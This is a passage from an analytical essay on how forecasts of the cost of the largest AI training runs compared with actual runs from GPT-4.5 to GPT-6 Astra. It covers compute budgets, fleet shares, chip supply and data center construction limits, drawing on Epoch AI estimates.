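The last column sets b to 1.7, because Epoch AI finds that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Halving the price then keeps the largest runs affordable for another two years, instead of nine and a half months. This is the most favorable case for the shared-fleet explanation, since even a modest saving lasts longer when budgets grow almost as fast as the cost of runs.

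If b is larger than g, a run that is affordable today stays affordable, so there is no date of becoming unaffordable for shared use to delay. Developers have recently been in that position. Epoch AI estimates that computing bills have grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year.

### What a computing bill allows

A developer's computing bill gives another estimate of the largest affordable run:

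cost of the run = yearly computing bill × run share

The bill already includes the benefits of shared use, so multiplying the result by another factor of two would count them twice.

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. The table's last column shows the share of the fleet that a six-month run would occupy if the fleet stayed the same size all year.

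| Run share | 2025 | 2026 | Part of the fleet in use for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $1.6 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| 30% | $4.8 billion | $15 billion | 60% |

At $2 per H100-hour, with each H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, $5 billion buys 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about a seventh as many.

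Only one amount in the table exceeds $13.25 billion. A $13.25 billion run would have cost almost twice OpenAI's computing bill in 2024 and 83% of it in 2025. In 2026 it would take 26.5%, but the chips it would use make even that share doubtful.

About half of OpenAI's computing served customers in 2025. If that is still true, a six-month run can use at most the other half of the fleet, which would cost 25% of the year's computing bill, or $12.5 billion. A run that large would leave no chips for experiments. OpenAI could spend more on a longer run, but the model would then come out later, giving competitors more time to improve theirs.

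OpenAI would probably stop well short of that limit, because experiments become more valuable as they become scarcer. Suppose that the value of a year's research is proportional to

r^0.1 × (1 − r)^0.9

where r is the fraction of research computing that goes to the final run. The exponents are invented, but they make 10% the best choice, which is about what OpenAI chose in 2024. If research gets half of the total bill, this corresponds to a run share of 5%.

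Doubling the run share to 10% lowers the value of the research by only 4%. Raising it to 30% lowers the value by 42%, because experiments then get 40% of the research computing instead of 90%. So OpenAI could double its largest run while losing little research value if it had a reason to, but with a sixfold increase it would lose much of it. The best fraction in this model doesn't depend on the budget or the price of a chip-hour, so cheaper computing enlarges the final run and the experiments in the same proportion.

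Taking chips from customers instead is usually more expensive, because the developer loses the customers' payments or has to rent replacement chips. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper capacity at its own dedicated sites as they open, which would make replacement chips cheaper.

Some of the chips that run a developer's models aren't available to the developer at any price. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including the chips Microsoft uses for this would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but can't decide how Microsoft uses the chips.

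### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's largest known run of 2024, for GPT-4.5, cost about $400 million. OpenAI's computing bill more than doubled in 2025, so at the same run share it could have spent over $900 million on one run. Instead, it trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5. If a chip-hour cost about the same for both runs, GPT-5's run share was below 2.5%.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new methods of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training. OpenAI could therefore get a better model from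 a smaller run.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training problems than it had time to prepare while Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming. Its total research spending still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI could afford a final run the size of GPT-4.5's, but it lacked time and perhaps computing for experiments.

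Other developers made similar choices. For two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said a developer needs to get its methods right in experiments before committing to a long and expensive run. The article gives Grok 4 as an example of what can go wrong. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it didn't perform markedly better in evaluations than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

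Grok 4 is nevertheless the largest known run of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, based partly on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI speculatively puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $200 million at $2 per H100-hour. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were designed to use 10 to 25 times as much computing as GPT-4. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these models would be about as large as Grok 4 or somewhat smaller.

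The best-documented large run of 2026 is GPT-6 Astra's. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, and that Brockman called it OpenAI's first run above that number. *GPT 6*, a page of outside estimates, places the pretraining between about January and July 2026. Six months on 100,000 chips is about 440 million chip-hours.

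Half a year on the cluster would cost about $0.9 billion at the rate in Epoch AI's model, which is $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data center. This assumes that each of the 100,000 chips needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, for a total of about 200 megawatts. Renting the chips at the March 2026 H100 price, counting each as 2.5 H100s, would cost $2.6 billion. The first estimate leaves out a cloud provider's profit, and the second is probably too high because newer chips tend to rent for less per operation. The actual cost was most likely between the two. It would be somewhat higher if the whole cluster also worked on reinforcement learning in August.

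| Model | Year of the run or release | H100-equivalent hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2024 | 185 million | $0.4 billion |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 100 million | $0.2 billion |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 246 million | $0.5 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1.1 billion | $0.9–2.6 billion |

GPT-6 Astra used about six times as many H100-equivalent hours as GPT-4.5, so the decrease with GPT-5 was temporary, as Epoch AI had expected. But the run accounted for only 2% to 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend. It used 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of the fleet OpenAI had at the start of the year. GPT-4.5 had occupied between a fifth and a half of a much smaller fleet. The largest run's share of the fleet fell because the fleet grew much faster than the run did.

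Some people in the industry quote higher costs. Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, said that training a leading model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion and that a developer needs $20 billion to $30 billion of revenue to earn it back, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. If training GPT-6 Astra cost $3 billion to $5 billion, OpenAI would have paid about $7 to $11.50 per chip-hour. Google pays SpaceX about $11.50, but OpenAI rents most of its computing on long contracts and presumably pays less. Patel's estimate may also include the cost of experiments.

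Grok 5 could be larger than GPT-6 Astra. SpaceX was training it at Colossus 2 in May 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the company planned to expand the site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A run that used all of them for 168 days would cost $13.25 billion at $2.35 per H100-hour. But in May, SpaceX had not finished the expansion and was renting part of the site to Anthropic, so Grok 5 would have had to train on far fewer chips, at least at first.

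No known run has therefore come close to costing $13.25 billion, more than three years after the CSET trend would have passed that amount. GPT-6 Astra cost at most a fifth as much, and even buying its cluster would have cost only about $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt. A run on the next cluster may come closer. Huang mentioned plans for 400,000 chips, which would cost about $30 billion to buy on the same assumptions. A six-month run on all of them would cost between $3.4 billion and $10.3 billion at the two prices used for GPT-6 Astra.

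### Dividing the forecast error

Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the 3.4-month doubling would end within two or three years. Some readers took a stronger forecast from such calculations, that the money for larger runs would soon run out, and that forecast failed. It failed partly because of how forecasters priced runs and how fast they expected runs to grow, and partly because of how much money became available.

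The price and the growth rate are the easiest to compare. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year, its amortized cost will be about $1 billion at the start of 2027, and renting the same chips would cost about twice as much. The table gives the date when the largest run reaches $13.25 billion under each combination of price and growth rate.

| Growth of the largest run | At rental prices | At half the rental price |
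|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months, as extrapolated | May 2023 | September 2023 |
| 2.4-fold a year, as measured | Early 2029 | End of 2029 |

Correcting both the price and the growth rate moves the date by more than six and a half years. The lower price accounts for 3.4 months of this shift if it is corrected before the growth rate, and 9.5 months if it is corrected after. That is between 4% and 12% of the shift, and slower growth accounts for the rest. No calculation can narrow this range, because how far a lower price moves the date depends on the growth rate.

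The price matters much more for a forecaster who charged the run for the entire cluster. At 20 times the amortized cost, the slower trend reaches $13.25 billion in mid-2026 instead of at the end of 2029, almost three and a half years too early. But the best-documented forecasts didn't use that price.

Grok 4 shows how far actual runs fell behind the extrapolation. By July 2025, when xAI released the model, the CSET trend would have reached 4.5 × 10²⁹ operations, 900 times as many as Grok 4's run used. At the price per operation Lohn and Musser used, a run of that size would have cost $2.3 trillion, about 4,800 times as much as Grok 4 cost. Each of Grok 4's operations cost about a fifth of that price. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller run accounts for 80% of the difference in cost.

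Better chips and lower rents explain much of the fivefold fall in price. Using amortized cost instead of rent doesn't explain any of it in this case, because Epoch AI got $490 million for Grok 4 with both methods.

The slower trend might be a result of cost, in which case it isn't a separate explanation. If developers wanted to train far larger models but couldn't pay for them, the forecasters were right that money would limit growth. That is certainly true at the extreme end of the earlier, faster trend, since nobody could have spent $2.3 trillion on Grok 4, but it is less convincing for the early years. When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the earlier trend had reached 5 million petaFLOPS-days, about 20 times the compute used for GPT-4. A run of that size would have cost $2.3 billion, which OpenAI probably couldn't have raised at the time. But GPT-4 cost well under $100 million,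 and Microsoft could have paid for a run somewhere between those amounts if both companies had thought it worthwhile.

GPT-5 is stronger evidence that developers had reasons other than money, because OpenAI had already paid for a larger run a year earlier. How much each reason contributed is unknown. To measure that, we would need to know how large a model each developer would have trained if computing had been free, given the data, networks and methods it had at the time.

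Forecasters also underestimated the total money available. Anthropic's computing bill rose about 90-fold in less than three years, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. Lohn and Musser had calculated less than half as much, $450 billion, for a year of the Apollo program. The whole industry was therefore spending sums that in 2022 had looked implausible for a single run, and a run like GPT-6 Astra's accounted for less than 0.3% of the total.

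This makes it hard to say how much of the error came from the total money. No run came near the forecast limits of $13.25 billion (Lohn and Musser) or $20 billion (Carey), so growth could continue without raising them. But the total money did matter for runs of the size that developers actually trained. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, so a run costing that much would have used a whole year of revenue. In 2026, the same run took 4% of OpenAI's computing budget.

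Shared use also contributed to the total by making chips safer for developers to order and for lenders to finance. The earlier models contributed too, by bringing in customers. Separating these effects would require knowing how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic could have rented without a product to sell. The factor of two between rental and amortized cost leaves out this indirect effect of shared use, which could be much larger.

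### Why a larger share of the fleet doesn't sustain growth

A developer that has been using 6% of its yearly computing for the largest run can raise that to 30% and get a run five times as large. It can do so only once, and a further fivefold increase would take 150% of its computing. If runs grow by a factor of G each year and the fleet by a factor of F, the run share rises from s₀ to s₁ in

years = log (s₁ ÷ s₀) ÷ log (G ÷ F)

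Training computing for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in computing power in both 2024 and 2025. If both rates continued, the run share would take seven years to rise from 6% to 30%. If the fleet grew only 2.2-fold a year, the same rise would take just under two years. Epoch AI used that slower rate for OpenAI's stock of computing in an article on construction times, and concluded that developers could keep increasing their runs fivefold a year for only one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their computing. After that, runs can grow no faster than the fleet.

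How fast the fleet can keep growing depends partly on how much of the world's computing the leading developers already use. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025, and their share was rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20%, and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

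Developers can make this gain only once, too. They can gain less than one would expect from the figures, because cloud companies have promised many of the remaining chips to other customers under long contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy out some of those customers, as Anthropic in effect did at Colossus. Google, Meta and SpaceX are also expanding their laboratories, and the five largest developers together already used nearly half of the world's AI computing.

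The supply of chips has been growing more slowly than runs have. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If the world's total capacity settled into the same 2.5-fold growth, runs could still grow fivefold a year for a while by using a larger share of it. Raising the run share from 6% to 30% and the two developers' share of the world's chips from 20% to 100% would make runs 25 times as large as they would otherwise be. Runs would double relative to the supply each year, so they would use up that factor of 25 in about four and a half years, even if every other user of AI chips had given them up by then.

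The computing capacity of the largest data center also limits the size of runs that stay at one site. That capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Connecting several sites removes this limit, but the developer still needs enough of them.

New capacity also takes longer to build at a larger scale. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for it:

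| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

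A shared fleet lets a developer enlarge one run without waiting for a new data center. OpenAI can move chips from experiments within weeks or months, whereas a new data center takes years. The time saved may matter more to OpenAI than a lower price, since it gave up a larger GPT-5 mainly for lack of time. But once a developer has moved all the chips it can spare from other work to its largest run, it has to wait for new construction to enlarge the run further.

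Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's computing was then worth a little over $15 billion. If it grew 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay that to about 2035. Growing 67-fold, from $15 billion to $1 trillion, adds only about two years to the wait. The rest of the delay comes from assuming that investors wait to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next one.

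Investors have been less cautious than that so far. OpenAI planned to triple its computing bill in 2026, and Anthropic signed about $900 billion in commitments, some running to the 2040s, before most of the capacity existed. If developers order several expansions at once, the waits overlap, and the 2035 date looks too late. Construction can also go faster than usual. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, although Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five years.

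Ordering earlier doesn't reduce the amount of money needed. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can quadruple their computing each year only if the world's total quadruples too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending stayed constant, developers would still add chips every year, and newer chips would do more for the same money, but their largest runs would grow much more slowly than fivefold a year.
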